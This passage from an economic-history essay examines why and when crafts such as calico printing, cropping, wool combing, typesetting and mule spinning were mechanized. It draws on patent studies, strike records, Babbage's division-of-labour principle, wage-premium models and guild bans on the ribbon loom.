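Next they estimated the wages each company's customers paid, using the countries where the company had patented before the study period as a rough guide to where it sold its machines. For example, one German company might have 80% of its earlier patents in country A and 20% in country B, while another has the reverse. If low-skill wages rise by 10% in A and stay flat in B, the first company's customers face an average increase of 8% and the second's an increase of 2%. Both companies face the same conditions at home, so the German economy cannot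 explain any difference between them. The full study makes this calculation for 3,236 companies and 41 countries between 1997 and 2011.

A 1% rise in the wages customers paid low-skill workers led to between 2% and 5% more automation patents two years later. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. At an elasticity of 3, a 5% wage rise multiplies the number of patents by 1.05³, or about 1.158, so a company that would have applied for 20 automation patents in a year would apply for about 23. The same wage rise increases patents by about 10% at an elasticity of 2 and about 28% at an elasticity of 5.

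The same companies' other machinery patents did not respond to wages. This helps to rule out a boom abroad that raised both wages and demand for all kinds of machinery. Turnip cutters serve as the same check in the study of British farms.

Hémous and colleagues also found that higher minimum wages were associated with more automation patents. Germany's Hartz labour-market reforms of 2003–05 increased the supply of labour and lowered its cost, especially for low-skilled workers. After the reforms, foreign companies that depended more on the German market produced fewer automation inventions, both compared with other foreign companies and relative to their own inventions of other kinds.

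Higher wages for high-skilled workers reduced automation patents by about as much as higher wages for low-skilled workers increased them. The 16% increase in the example therefore assumes that only low-skill wages rise. If all wages rose by 5%, the two effects would roughly cancel. Hémous and colleagues explain that machinery tends to replace low-skilled workers but needs skilled workers alongside it. In the break-even rule, the skilled worker's pay is then part of the cost of running the machine, not part of the saving.

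These are effects on the number of patents, and patents differ enormously in value. A 16% rise in patents does not mean that 16% more workers lose their jobs. Over a long period, the effect on invention could still be larger than a shortage's effect on adoption, because adoption stops once every farm that can use a thresher has one, while each new invention can lead to others.

### Scarce labourers and skilled trades

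In all of these cases, the labour that became scarce or expensive was mostly less skilled. Threshing by hand was monotonous winter work for farm labourers, and landowners in the Mississippi floodplain had relied on Black workers because their wages were low. The evidence that scarce labour speeds up mechanization is now fairly strong, but it comes from low-paid work.

This evidence also compares the same work in different places. It helps to explain why a farmer in Smithdon bought a thresher before a farmer in Clackclose, who could have bought the same machine. But croppers and masons did different work, and the machines that might have replaced them were not equally hard to build. A 5% wage rise in both trades could have brought the shearing frame forward by years and done nothing to mechanise bricklaying.

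The finding on high-skill wages also does not show that skilled trades are safe from automation. It is an average across skilled workers in general, many of whom design, program or maintain automated equipment. A calico printer was skilled, but the cylinder machine took over his job, so his wage was part of the saving from using the machine.

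## Which skills machines could copy, and which held out

High wages raise the reward for inventing a machine, but how hard the machine is to build depends on the work. A machine could crop cloth by moving a pair of shears across it, whereas nobody in 1800 knew how to build one that laid bricks.

The difficulty is easiest to see by comparing a craftsman's work with that of the first successful machine, which was often surprisingly different.

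### Calico printing

A block printer dipped his block in colour, set it on the cloth exactly where the last impression ended, and struck it. A child called a tearer kept the colour spread evenly for him. Much of the skill lay in placing the block accurately, which he had to do 448 times for each piece of cloth.

The cylinder machine that Thomas Bell patented in 1783 made the placing unnecessary. According to Spartacus Educational's *Cylinder Printing*, an engraved copper cylinder turned in a trough of colour, and a close-fitting steel blade scraped off the excess, leaving colour in the engraved lines. The cloth picked up the pattern as it passed between the engraved cylinder and another above it. Because the engraving ran all the way round, each turn began where the previous one had finished.

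The labour saved by machine printing depended on the number of colours. According to Greysmith (1985), in a thesis on the printed-textile industry, an observer in 1808 put a day's output at 8 pieces for a block printer and 200 for a machine. The block printer worked with a tearer, and the machine needed a man and one or two children, so output per person was 17 to 25 times higher by machine, far short of the hundredfold saving that Cunningham reports. But a block printer had to go over the cloth again for each colour, while a machine with several cylinders printed all the colours at once. With four colours, output per person would have been 67 to 100 times higher by machine.

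The early machines were worst at printing several colours, however. Each cylinder had to print in exact alignment with the others, and Greysmith finds that this remained troublesome until after 1850. The first cylinders were also narrow, so a pattern had to repeat every 9 to 12 inches. This suited dress prints but not curtains, and manufacturers could not print furnishing fabrics by roller until after 1815. They seldom used rollers for silk, because a machine could ruin yards of expensive cloth before anyone stopped it, whereas a block printer's mistake might spoil only one impression and pass unnoticed.

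Engraving a cylinder by hand could take months. In the 1850s it cost about £56, eight times as much as stamping a small design over the whole surface. A journeyman earning 25s a week, the usual figure that Parliament heard in 1807, and printing eight pieces a day cost about 6¼d a piece in wages. The hand-engraved cylinder therefore cost as much as paying him to print roughly 2,150 pieces in one colour, and the stamped one as much as paying him to print about 270. The wage and the engraving costs are fifty years apart, and blocks cost money to cut too, but the comparison explains why short runs stayed with the block printers.

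Bell's printing machine, patented in 1783, took over only part of the block printers' trade. In 1813, a printer named John Bury told his father that good block work was scarce and much in demand. One Lancashire shop is a less typical example of deskilling than it seems. It had 55 apprentices and two journeymen in 1794, which *The Industrial Revolution* attributes to mass dismissals of journeymen in slack periods, and by 1803 it employed 51 journeymen and 44 apprentices. In 1869, the secretary of the block printers' union still counted 1,700 block printers in Lancashire.

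Inventors also tried to mechanize the block printer's own movements. The most successful attempt was the Perrotine, a French machine of 1834 that pressed blocks onto the cloth. It appeared half a century after the cylinder, and English printers never used it much.

### Cropping

The machines that replaced the croppers stayed much closer to the hand method. A gig mill carried the cropper's teazles on a turning drum, and rollers drew the cloth slowly over it. *Woollen Manufacture*, an 1819 article in the Cyclopaedia, describes the best Yorkshire models. The workman sewed the ends of the cloth together so that it went round continuously, usually three or four times. The cloth came down from the ceiling with the dressed side facing the light, and the workman still had to judge when it was ready. He then cut the stitches and took it away.

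The shearing frame did the same for cutting the nap. It carried ordinary cropping shears on a carriage that travelled across the cloth while a crank opened and closed the blades. One man could mind more than one pair, and if he minded two that each cut as fast as he had by hand, the labour needed for each piece fell by half. Benjamin Gott introduced the frames at Leeds, and Cunningham notes that employers who adopted them could do without some of their men. Later machines replaced the shears with spiral blades on a revolving cylinder.

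More than three hundred years passed between the first gig mill and the end of the croppers' trade, a long delay if the machines were so simple. Part of the explanation may be that the name "gig mill" covered two different machines. Wiltshire manufacturers introduced a gig mill about 1802, and according to *The Industrial Revolution* it was unclear at the time whether this was the machine Parliament had banned in the sixteenth century.

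The cloth was another obstacle. William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer, claimed in 1844 that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813, unlike cloth from the West of England, was not fit for finishing on a gig mill, and that he had been the first to make Yorkshire cloth that suited the frames. His claim was self-serving and must have been exaggerated, because crowds in Yorkshire were attacking both machines in 1812. But it is plausible for some kinds of cloth. A cropper could feel a weak or uneven patch and ease off, which a gig mill's drum could not do, so manufacturers had to make such cloth more uniform before they could use the machine on it.

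Employers also had to be sure that the machine did not damage the product. The parliamentary committee that considered gig mills in 1806 focused mostly on quality. Once its members believed that the mill worked at least as well as a man, they lost interest in restricting it.

### Wool combing

A woolcomber worked with two heated combs, each with rows of long steel teeth. He fixed one to a post, loaded it with oiled wool and drew the other through it until the fibres lay straight. Then he pulled the long fibres off by hand in a continuous band, called the top, which went to the worsted spinner. The short fibres, called noil, stayed in the teeth and sold for much less.

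Combing straightened the fibres and sorted them by length. Cartwright's machine of the early 1790s did the straightening quite well, using a mechanical arm that imitated the comber's to lash wool onto a large circular comb. On long, coarse wool the result was good enough to sell. With fine or shorter wool, the early machines left too many short fibres and knots in the top (the combed long fibres), which made the yarn weak and lumpy. They also broke long fibres that a careful comber would have saved, turning expensive top into cheap noil (the short fibres combed out).

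Spoiled wool could make a machine unprofitable. The employer in the earlier example gained 12s a week from his machine, but if it also spoiled 15s worth of wool a week, he would have lost 3s. High wages for combers could have offset this loss. A better machine could have too, but it took fifty years to arrive.

Josué Heilmann, an inventor from Alsace, solved the problem in the 1840s with a machine that did not imitate the comber's arm. A pair of jaws gripped a tuft of fibres near one end while a comb cleaned the other, then the machine drew the tuft through a second comb to clean the part that the jaws had held. Fibres too short to reach the jaws fell out with the noil. The machine thus sorted fibres by the distance between the jaws and the comb, a job the comber had done by feel. By the early 1850s Samuel Lister and others in Yorkshire had machines good enough for fine wool, and the hand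 trade soon collapsed.

### Typesetting and glass bottles

A compositor picked metal letters one at a time from a case with a compartment for each character and lined them up in a small tray. At the end of each line, he adjusted the spaces between words until the line filled the width of the column, which printers call justification. After printing, somebody had to return every letter to its compartment.

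From the 1820s, inventors designed keyboard machines that released ready-made letters in order. These machines took over picking out letters, which looks like the bulk of the job. But a person still had to justify each line, because the right width for the first space depends on every word that follows it on the line. Someone also had to put the letters back into their compartments. Because the machines did neither task, they saved too little to be worth their price and frequent breakdowns.

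Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype, which a New York newspaper first used in 1886, avoided both problems. Its keyboard released small brass moulds instead of letters, with a wedge between each pair of words. When the operator finished typing a line, the machine pushed all the wedges up together, widening the spaces equally until the line was full. It then cast the whole line in molten metal. Each mould had its own pattern of notches, which guided it back to the right channel. After printing, workers melted the metal down, so they didn't have to sort any type.

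Bottle making held out because early machines could not gather molten glass. A worker called a gatherer dipped an iron pipe into the furnace and turned it until the right amount of glass clung to the end. Machines of the 1880s could shape and blow a bottle, but only after a gatherer had brought them the glass. In 1903 Michael Owens of Toledo, Ohio, had a machine that sucked glass straight into a mould. The mould held the right quantity, so a gatherer no longer had to judge it.

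Inventors could mechanize the obvious motion in combing, typesetting and bottle making decades before they could mechanize a judgement that each trade also required. A comber had to judge how long a fibre was, a typesetter how wide a space should be, and a bottle maker how much glass to take. Inventors succeeded when they arranged the work so that nobody had to make that judgement.

### Babbage's principle

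Most craftsmen did several tasks in turn, some difficult and some not. The mathematician Charles Babbage visited many British workshops while trying to get his mechanical calculating engine built. Adam Smith had argued that dividing work among specialists makes them quicker, saves the time lost in changing jobs and encourages inventions. Babbage's *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832) added that dividing the work also lets an employer buy exactly the skill each step needs. A man who makes the whole article has to be skilled enough for the hardest step, and his employer pays for that skill even while he does the easiest.

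Suppose step i takes tᵢ hours and a worker just good enough for it earns wᵢ an hour. Then

cost with divided labour = t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + … + tₙwₙ

cost with one craftsman = (highest w) × (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Dividing work among people on different wages lowers the wage bill, even if nobody works faster. In Babbage's example, ten people made a pound of pins with 7.7 hours of combined labour, for about 13d in wages. The best-paid man, who coated the pins with tin, earned 6s a day, and a boy who helped to make the heads earned 4½d a day. If the best-paid man had done every step at the same speed, the pins would have cost 46d in wages. The steps that needed a man earning more than 5s a day took only about a seventeenth of the time.

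Babbage thought that dividing work also prepared it for machines. Someone who does only one simple operation is likely to improve the tool for it, and once each operation has its own tool, an engineer can connect the tools to a single source of power. But dividing the work also reduced the wages a machine could save. In Babbage's figures, women fixed the heads onto the pins, which took four of the 7.7 hours needed to make a pound of pins and cost 5d. If a man on 6s a day had done it, the cost would have been 24d. Dividing the work therefore made a heading machine easier to design but removed most of the savings in wages. This is one reason to expect employers to divide a well-paid craft first and mechanize it later, after most of the work has passed to lower-paid workers.

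The American pin machine that Babbage went on to describe also followed the hand process only loosely. Workers made each head separately from a tiny coil of wire, then hammered it onto the pin. The machine instead formed the head by pressing the end of the pin into a conical hollow, which eliminated the longest step of the hand process.

Babbage applied the same reasoning to mental work. In the 1790s the French government commissioned an enormous set of mathematical tables from the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who divided the job among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second group calculated key values from them. The third and largest group, most of whom knew only how to add and subtract, filled in the rest. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the third group's work.

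### Counting operations in 1899

In 1894 the United States Congress asked its Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how machinery had changed production. His office took five years and published the results as *Hand and Machine Labor*. It covers 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods, each narrowly defined, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. For each product, Wright's agents compared a workshop using traditional methods with a factory using the most modern ones. They listed every operation in order, with the workers, their job titles, the tools, any steam or water power, and the time taken, and noted which factory operation matched which hand operation. Wright admitted that his staff could not aggregate all the data.

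In *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitized the tables comparing hand and factory production. On average, the factory needed about a seventh of the labour time to make the same quantity of the same product. Making the shoes took 72 operations by hand and 173 in the factory, of which only 80 used steam power. Some of the hand work disappeared because the product changed. A shoemaker traced each customer's foot and carved a wooden form to match, which took nearly an hour a pair, while the factory bought forms in standard sizes.

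Powered machinery explains less of the saving than Wright expected. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, studied 4,405 operations that existed under both methods. The factory took 17% of the hand time on average, but it used power in only 55% of these operations. They measured the time saved in natural logarithms, because proportional savings then add up. The average difference was 1.761 (since e^−1.761 is about 0.17), and power accounted for 1.037 of it wherever a factory used power. So

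share of the saving due to power = (1.037 × 0.552) ÷ 1.761 = 0.325

or about a third. Factory owners may have installed power where they expected the largest gains, which would exaggerate its effect. To allow for this, a member of the team who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs describing the hand operations, without seeing the rest of the data, according to whether anyone could have mechanized such work by 1900. "Cutting", "sewing" and "smoothing" went on one list, and "overseeing", "finishing" and "marking" on the other. Using the lists to predict where factories installed power reduces its share of the saving to about a quarter. Much of the remainder went with a finer division of labour and longer production runs.

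The verbs are also the closest we have to a direct measure of how hard each task was to mechanize. Factories were about 32 percentage points more likely to use power in an operation whose verb was on the first list. That is a strong relationship, but an expert in 1890s machinery would almost certainly have remembered which operations people mechanized. Verbs are also crude labels. Cropping, for example, was part of cloth finishing, and machines had taken it over by the 1820s.

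Factories seem to have shown little tendency to mechanize skilled operations first. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) classified workers by job title. In hand workshops, skilled craftsmen had supplied 44% of the working time in operations that factories later powered, and 42% in operations that factories left unpowered. If expensive skill had been the main target, the gap should have been much wider. However, job titles are only a rough guide to pay, and the figures show which operations had power by the 1890s, not the order in which they got it.

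Skilled work still declined almost everywhere. Across all the matched operations, craftsmen's share of the time fell from 43% to 12%. It fell to 8% where factories used power, and to 17% or 18% where they did not. Atack and colleagues attribute only 16% of the deskilling to power and considerably more to the division of labour, which fits Babbage's account. The job titles probably overstate the loss of skill. A "machine hand" counts as semi-skilled, but a writer in 1912 described a shoe-trimming machine that would cut into the upper unless its operator handled the shoe quickly and precisely.

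A third of the factory operations were new, including tending the steam engine, supervising workers, and inspecting and packing the goods. Only about 4% of the hand operations had been dropped. The new operations took up 16% of factory time, while the abandoned ones had taken 3% of hand time, and Atack and colleagues conclude from this comparison that new tasks added to the demand for labour. But factory production took only about a seventh as long as hand production, so the new operations took about 2% of the original hand time, slightly less than the abandoned ones had. The new tasks therefore created very little work per item, and manufacturing employment grew because factories sold so much more.

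The study's limits affect all of these results. Wright's office did not choose the products at random, and it looked for the most advanced factories. For about three-quarters of the products, the agents could not find a suitable hand workshop still in business, so they relied on old records or people who remembered the work.

### Repetition, standard materials and checkable results

Economists and historians often say that machines took over work that was repetitive, used standard materials and produced a result that was easy to check. The table applies this description to the trades discussed so far. The entries are judgements, some of them debatable.

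| Work | Repetitive? | Uniform material? | Easy to check? | Machines in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning cotton | Yes | No | Yes | Late 18th century |
| Printing small calico patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early 19th century |
| Cropping | Yes | Only for some cloth | Yes | 1820s |
| Combing fine wool | Yes | No | Yes | 1850s |
| Setting type | The motion, but not the text | Yes | Yes | 1890s |
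| Blowing bottles | Yes | No | Yes | After 1903 |
| Laying bricks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by 1850 |

Repetitiveness best predicts which work was mechanized. Nearly everything that employers mechanized was repetitive, and work that varied from one job to the next tended to survive. When American factories began to make ploughs and tools, the blacksmiths' shops that survived did so by repairing them. Block printers kept the work of printing large calico designs in short runs for similar reasons.

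Ease of checking can't explain why some trades were automated before others, because the work was easy to check in all of them. It probably did affect adoption, as the committee of 1806 suggests. The cost of a mistake seems to distinguish the trades better. Printers used rollers for cheap cotton but kept using blocks for silk, although a flaw was equally visible on both.

Cotton spinning was mechanised even though raw cotton is irregular and hand spinners controlled the thread by touch. Arkwright's rollers worked because cotton fibres are fairly similar in length, so he could set the distance between the rollers to suit them. Wool and flax were harder to spin by machine, and hand spinners of those fibres kept their work longer. An irregular material can delay a machine by a few years or by half a century, depending on how soon someone finds a way to handle it.

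Bricklaying is the worst exception, because it has all three traits and still held out. Bricks are about as standard as a material can be, and anyone with a plumb line can check a wall. But the description leaves out that the other trades worked with cloth, wool and type, which can all move past a stationary machine. A bricklaying machine would have had to travel to each site, stand on rough ground and climb as the wall went up. A fourth trait could cover this, but adding a condition for each exception would produce a rule that fits every past case and can't predict new ones.

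The people who knew these trades best were not much better at prediction. In 1794, a visitor to the combing mill at Tiverton, where children ran the machine, had good reason to expect woolcombers to be out of work within a few years.

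## Strikes, wage premiums and machines built to replace organized workers

Some employers wanted machines as much to control the workforce as to save on wages. A mill owner still had to pay rent and interest while a strike kept his machines idle. In the earlier break-even example, an employer paying each worker 15s a week lost 8s a week by using the machine, or about £21 a year. If the machine also prevented a strike every two years that would have cost him £50, he would gain about £4 a year overall.

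### The self-acting mule

The best-known machine built to defeat a strike is the self-acting mule. Samuel Crompton's original mule of about 1780 combined the rollers of the water frame with the moving carriage of the jenny. The carriage drew the cotton out while the spindles twisted it, then ran back while they wound up the finished yarn. In the 1790s, mill owners began using water and steam to help drive mules. But the spinner still had to move the carriage and wind the yarn by hand (Tertzakian 2024, *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labour in Mule Spinning*). Winding was the difficult part, because he had to first turn the spindles backwards to free the coil of yarn at each tip, then wind hundreds of threads at once into firm cones, adjusting the speed as the cones grew.

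In 1824–25 mule spinners went on strike around Hyde and Stalybridge, near Manchester. Andrew Ure, a chemist who wrote about the factory system ten years later, reported that several owners asked the machine makers Sharp and Co. for a mule that needed no spinner. The firm gave the job to its partner Richard Roberts, who had already improved the power loom but knew little about spinning. Within months he had a machine that reversed the spindles, wound the yarn and returned the carriage by itself. He patented it in 1825, and workers called it the Iron Man.

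Inventors were trying to build such a machine before the strike of 1824–25. A Manchester writer quoted by Aurich and Dittmar said in 1836 that inventors had been working on the problem for 24 years, most eagerly when manufacturers faced "an actual or threatened turn-out" (strike). The 1824–25 strike seems to have supplied the money and urgency to finish the machine.

Mills were slow to adopt the self-acting mule. Roberts's partners spent about £12,000 perfecting it, and he patented a better winding mechanism in 1830. At the end of 1834, just over 60 mills were using it on 300,000 to 400,000 spindles, perhaps 4% of the country's cotton spindles. It could not yet spin fine yarn, which mills kept spinning on hand mules for decades.

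Owners could also lengthen their existing mules so that one man could run a pair with 1,500 to 2,000 spindles and replace one or two other spinners. Ure described owners doing this partly to get rid of troublesome men. In the early 1830s, longer hand mules may well have put more spinners out of work than the Iron Man did.

### Why men kept the work

Employers expected Roberts's self-acting mule to let them replace men with cheaper women and children, yet men were still running most of Lancashire's mules at the end of the nineteenth century. Physical strength helps to explain how men got the work, but not why they kept it. Tertzakian studied 845 records of individual spinners who worked for the cotton manufacturer Samuel Oldknow between 1788 and 1792. Men and women received the same rate for the same yarn, but men came to dominate the finest yarn, which paid best. Spinners made it on longer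 mules that took considerable upper-body strength to work. The self-acting mule moved the carriage itself, so it should have reopened the job to women.

The economic historian William Lazonick argued in 1979 that employers kept men on largely as supervisors. The man in charge of a pair of mules, now called a minder, recruited the boys who mended broken threads and paid them out of his own piece earnings, so he had good reason to make them work hard. An owner who replaced him with a low-paid machine tender would have needed someone else to manage the boys. In 1986, Mary Freifeld gave more weight to skill, because the early self-actors still needed careful adjustment and few women had been able to learn the work. Tertzakian mentions two other explanations from this debate: the power of male unions to exclude others and the cost of changing an established system.

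Union power explains how spinners kept their position in the late nineteenth century better than it does for the 1830s. Early spinners' unions seldom lasted long, so they could hardly have protected the men by themselves. Once the minders had a strong union, they could defend an arrangement that already suited many employers, and later attempts to break up that arrangement failed.

Roberts's self-acting mule gave the owners some of what they wanted by weakening the spinners' bargaining position, but it did not eliminate their trade. In the wage series that Aurich and Dittmar use, pay on hand mules fell after 1825, and men on self-acting mules earned less than hand-mule spinners had.

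### Who told the story, and why

Ure toured the factory districts in 1834 with help from mill owners, whom he defended against critics and factory legislation. He wanted workers to believe that strikes destroyed their jobs. He also claimed that the aim of machinery was always "to supersede human labour altogether, or to diminish its cost". In his account, calico printers dictated hours, wages and the number of apprentices until manufacturers turned to machines that printed four or five colours at once.

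Karl Marx drew the opposite political lesson from the same events, but he agreed that strikes "have regularly given rise to the invention and application of new machines", which he saw as weapons against organized workers. Marx relied heavily on Ure for his account of factories, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The economic historian Kristine Bruland revived the argument in a 1982 article with three cases from textiles: the self-acting mule, calico printing and wool combing. She wanted to show that conflict, like prices, can direct invention. The mule is her strongest case. In calico printing, Bell's cylinder machine came decades before the disputes Ure described, so conflict probably explains the machine's later improvement and adoption better than its invention.

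Wool combing is the weakest of the three cases. Edward Tufnell, a government investigator hostile to unions, claimed in 1834 that a strike the year before had caused the invention of a combing machine that "wholly superseded" the strikers. But Cartwright had built a combing machine forty years earlier, and hand combing lasted into the 1850s. Tufnell may have meant one group of workers, but his claim was wrong about the trade as a whole.

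Employers could also defeat strikes without a machine. Bradford's combers and weavers struck for 23 weeks in 1825 and lost, decades before machines could comb fine wool well. *Textiles and Society in Bradford and Lawrence, USA, 1880-1920* attributes that strike to the arrival of factories and the replacement of hand labour, so mechanization seems to have caused this conflict.

The engineer William Fairbairn is a better witness because he described his own decision, although he did so long afterwards and as an employer justifying himself. When his boilermakers stopped work in 1837, he tried to reason with them, failed, and "determined to do without them" by building a riveting machine.

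### Counting strikes and patents

These cases leave out strikes that led to no invention, just as Rosenberg's examples leave out bottlenecks that led to none. Aurich and Dittmar therefore gathered more than 500 strike reports printed in *The Times* between 1790 and 1849, sorted them into 21 industries, and compared the number of reports with the number of patents in each industry and year. Each additional strike report was associated with about 1.2% more patents across industries and 2.3% more in textiles.

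They then looked at what changed in 1824, when Parliament repealed the Combination Acts and made unions legal. They state in their introduction that each extra strike report now went with a further 7.6% rise in textile patents. Their main estimates are 5% to 6%, or 8% to 9% when they include wages in a smaller group of industries. These figures measure how much the link between strikes and patents changed in textiles compared with other industries. The full effect of a strike report after 1824 was smaller, about 4%. The table gives the full effects, calculated from the main estimates.

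| Extra patents per strike report | Textiles, 1790–1823 | Textiles, 1824–49 | Other industries, 1790–1823 | Other industries, 1824–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing all years in an industry | 0.6% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Comparing years within the same decade | 1.8% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

In the comparison within decades, the link between strikes and patents grew by 2 percentage points in textiles and shrank by 4 points elsewhere, a 6-point difference. Most of that difference therefore comes from strikes no longer predicting patents in other industries, and it is hard to see why legal unions would have had that effect.

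The evidence for a causal link is stronger on some points than on others. Legalization was not a response to textile inventions. Its chief promoter, Francis Place, expected unions to break up once they were no longer persecuted, and the prime minister later said that he had not known what was in the bill. Patents rose in the year of a strike and the year after, but not in the year before. The link between strikes and patents remained when Aurich and Dittmar controlled for an industry's output and wages, which should remove much of the effect of booms. Strikes were also associated with more high-quality patents, measured by how often later writers referred to them, but not with more patents in the top 5%.

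Annual data cannot show whether a strike came before or after a patent in the same year. More seriously, textiles is a single industry, so anything else that changed there after 1824 could be mistaken for the effect of the law. Machine makers' share of textile patents rose sharply after 1824. Aurich and Dittmar see this as a response to stronger unions, but a growing machine-making industry could have produced more patents anyway. The wage check covers only four industries, too few for reliable margins of error.

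Their work was still in progress in 2023. Dittmar presented it in December 2025 under a new title that emphasizes legalization, according to Caltech's seminar notice, *Labor Market Conflict and Technical Change* (2025), which gives no new results. On the evidence so far, strikes probably sped up invention in textiles, but it is much less certain that legalizing unions strengthened the effect.

Employers had less need for a machine when they could use the law to break a strike. After the textile strikes of 1818–19, the authorities jailed the leaders under the Combination Acts, and patenting rose only slightly. It rose much more during the strikes of 1824–25, when unions were legal. *Labor Market Institutions in the Gilded Age of American Economic History* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2016) describes American employers later using police, militia and court orders against strikes over pay.

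### Why patents shifted towards less organized workers

Aurich and Dittmar matched 1,663 patents to 38 textile jobs, 13 of which had some union activity before 1824. After unions became legal, patents increased for both groups, but more for the 25 jobs without unions, especially in years with many strikes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if employers wanted to replace organized workers.

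An invention patented for use in a particular job does not necessarily eliminate that job. Aurich and Dittmar argue that many of these inventions made less skilled workers more useful, so mills could hire more of them and depend less on organized men. The wage evidence fits this. In cotton factories, wages in jobs that had paid above the median before 1824 fell by more than 25% relative to wages in other jobs. Jobs that first appear in the records after 1824 paid around 10 shillings a week, compared with around 20 shillings in the older jobs. If the new machines had mainly displaced unorganized workers, those workers' relative pay should have fallen.

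Inventors may also have preferred jobs whose workers could not organize against the machine. That would produce the same shift in patents, but it would not explain the wages. However, Aurich and Dittmar report in an appendix that strikes in a particular job also led to more inventions for that job.

### When a premium attracts a machine

Organized workers can often win a wage premium over what they would earn in their next best job. Licensing rules can also create premiums, as can employers who pay extra to get careful work. A manufacturer of fine yarn told Ure that saving on wages mattered little compared with having contented spinners, who regarded a place in his mill as "a fortune for life".

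Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that premiums attract automation even when it does the economy little good. Suppose a worker could earn w in the next best job, the employer pays a premium that multiplies this by μ, and a machine can do the same work for c. The employer installs it if

c < μw

Once the worker has moved to the next best job, the economy gains only if

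c < w

When c lies between w and μw, the employer profits and total output, after paying for the machine, falls.

Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. A machine that does the work for $24 an hour saves the employer $3 but costs the worker $7, so the economy is $4 worse off. It uses $24 worth of resources to free a worker who then produces $20 worth of something else. A machine that costs $19 an hour saves the employer $8, but the worker still loses $7, so the net gain is only $1.

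The example of the $19 machine is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate for the United States between 1980 and 2016. In the November 2025 version of their study, they find that automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' next best option, and assume that automation cut the cost of each task by about 30%. These savings raised productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 3% over the whole period. Moving workers out of the higher-paying jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3%.

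They also estimate that automation explains 52% of the growth in wage inequality between 500 groups of workers, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. Lost premiums account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. Automation raised the average real wage by about 0.5%, but would have raised it by about 4.5% if workers had not lost those premiums.

Part of the evidence is an unusual pattern of wage losses within each group. Where the share of a group's tasks taken over by automation was 10 percentage points higher, wages fell by about 16% among its lower-paid members but by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, they fell by about as much as at the bottom. The model predicts this pattern because workers without a premium have none to lose, and some of the best-paid jobs are too hard to automate. Industries with higher premiums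 also automated more.

The productivity estimate is less certain than the wage pattern. The 30% saving comes from research on industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every industry and every kind of automation. If the true saving were twice as large, the same loss would cancel less than half of it. The model also holds premiums fixed, although some waste would remain if they adjusted only partly. The mule spinners' pay fell after Roberts built his machine, so a premium can shrink before the machine has replaced many people.

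### Telling a premium from pay for skill

If two workers earn $27 an hour, one because of a wage premium and the other because of a skill that many employers want, only the first would have to take a job at $20 after being replaced.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use several measures to separate wage premiums from pay for skill. When they compare similar people across industries and occupations, the premium in automated jobs is 39%, but some of those people may be better at their work. Comparing the same person's pay before and after a layoff avoids this problem and gives 20%. They also look at how often people quit, since few leave a job that pays more than they could get anywhere else. This gives 28% to 45%, depending on which kind of quitting they count. Quit rates also help rule out hardship pay, because people have no special reason to keep a job whose extra pay only makes up for its drawbacks.

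None of these measures can fully separate a wage premium from the return on a skill that is useful in only one trade. Even if a calico printer's wage only repaid his apprenticeship, he would lose pay by leaving the trade and so would seldom quit. If equally trained outsiders could not get work at the same rate, some of the wage was probably a premium. A machine that makes the apprenticeship unnecessary also saves the cost of training future printers, which is a gain to the economy even though existing printers lose.

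The difference matters for forecasts because employers can bargain over a premium. If a machine costs $24, the worker whose next best job pays $20 would do better to accept $23 than to leave, and the employer would then have no reason to buy the machine. The worker whose skill would earn $27 elsewhere would refuse the cut and leave, so the employer would buy the machine if it could do the skilled work. A premium therefore makes a pay cut more likely, sometimes without the employer installing a machine, while pay for a widely wanted skill is safer until a machine can do the work.

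## Guild bans, petitions and machine breaking

People threatened by a machine could keep it out of their trade for decades, even if it worked and saved money, by persuading a government to forbid it. In much of Europe they did this through guilds, which were legally privileged associations of craft masters that controlled entry, training and methods in a town's trade. English guilds had lost most of their power before the Industrial Revolution, so English craftsmen relied on old Acts of Parliament, and some broke machines when those Acts failed to protect them.

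### How guilds controlled a trade

For several centuries before 1800, practising a craft in most European towns required a licence from its guild. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) describes guilds as exclusive organizations of middle-class businessmen, unlike trade unions. A boy served as an apprentice and then as a journeyman before the guild decided whether to admit him as a master. Most guilds refused Jews, migrants, men who could not afford the entrance fee and all women except masters' widows. Some also capped the number of masters. Seventeenth-century Paris, with half a million inhabitants, allowed only 72 master clockmakers. Keeping others out earned masters the kind of premium that encourages mechanization.

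Guilds also set rules for how members made their goods, and public courts punished those who disobeyed. In 1669 a town court fined a weaver named Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's annual wage for letting a female servant weave. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer explained why masters feared better methods. If a shoemaker with new tools made 70 shoes a day while others made 20, he wrote, it would ruin 100 or 200 shoemakers. One shoemaker working at that rate would displace only two or three others, so the writer must have expected the tools to spread.

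### The ribbon loom

The classic case of a banned machine is the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons side by side while an ordinary weaver made one at a time. Each ribbon had its own shuttle, and one bar drove all the shuttles together. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* that an untrained boy could work the loom by moving the bar back and forth, and that improved models wove 40 to 50 ribbons at once.

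Marx also collected the history of the bans. He repeats a hearsay story from an Italian book of 1636 that the authorities in Danzig had the inventor of such a loom secretly killed. Leiden's council banned the loom after ribbon weavers rioted, and the Dutch government restricted it for decades before permitting it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676. The Holy Roman Emperor forbade it throughout the German lands in 1685, and a later emperor renewed the ban in 1719. Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765.

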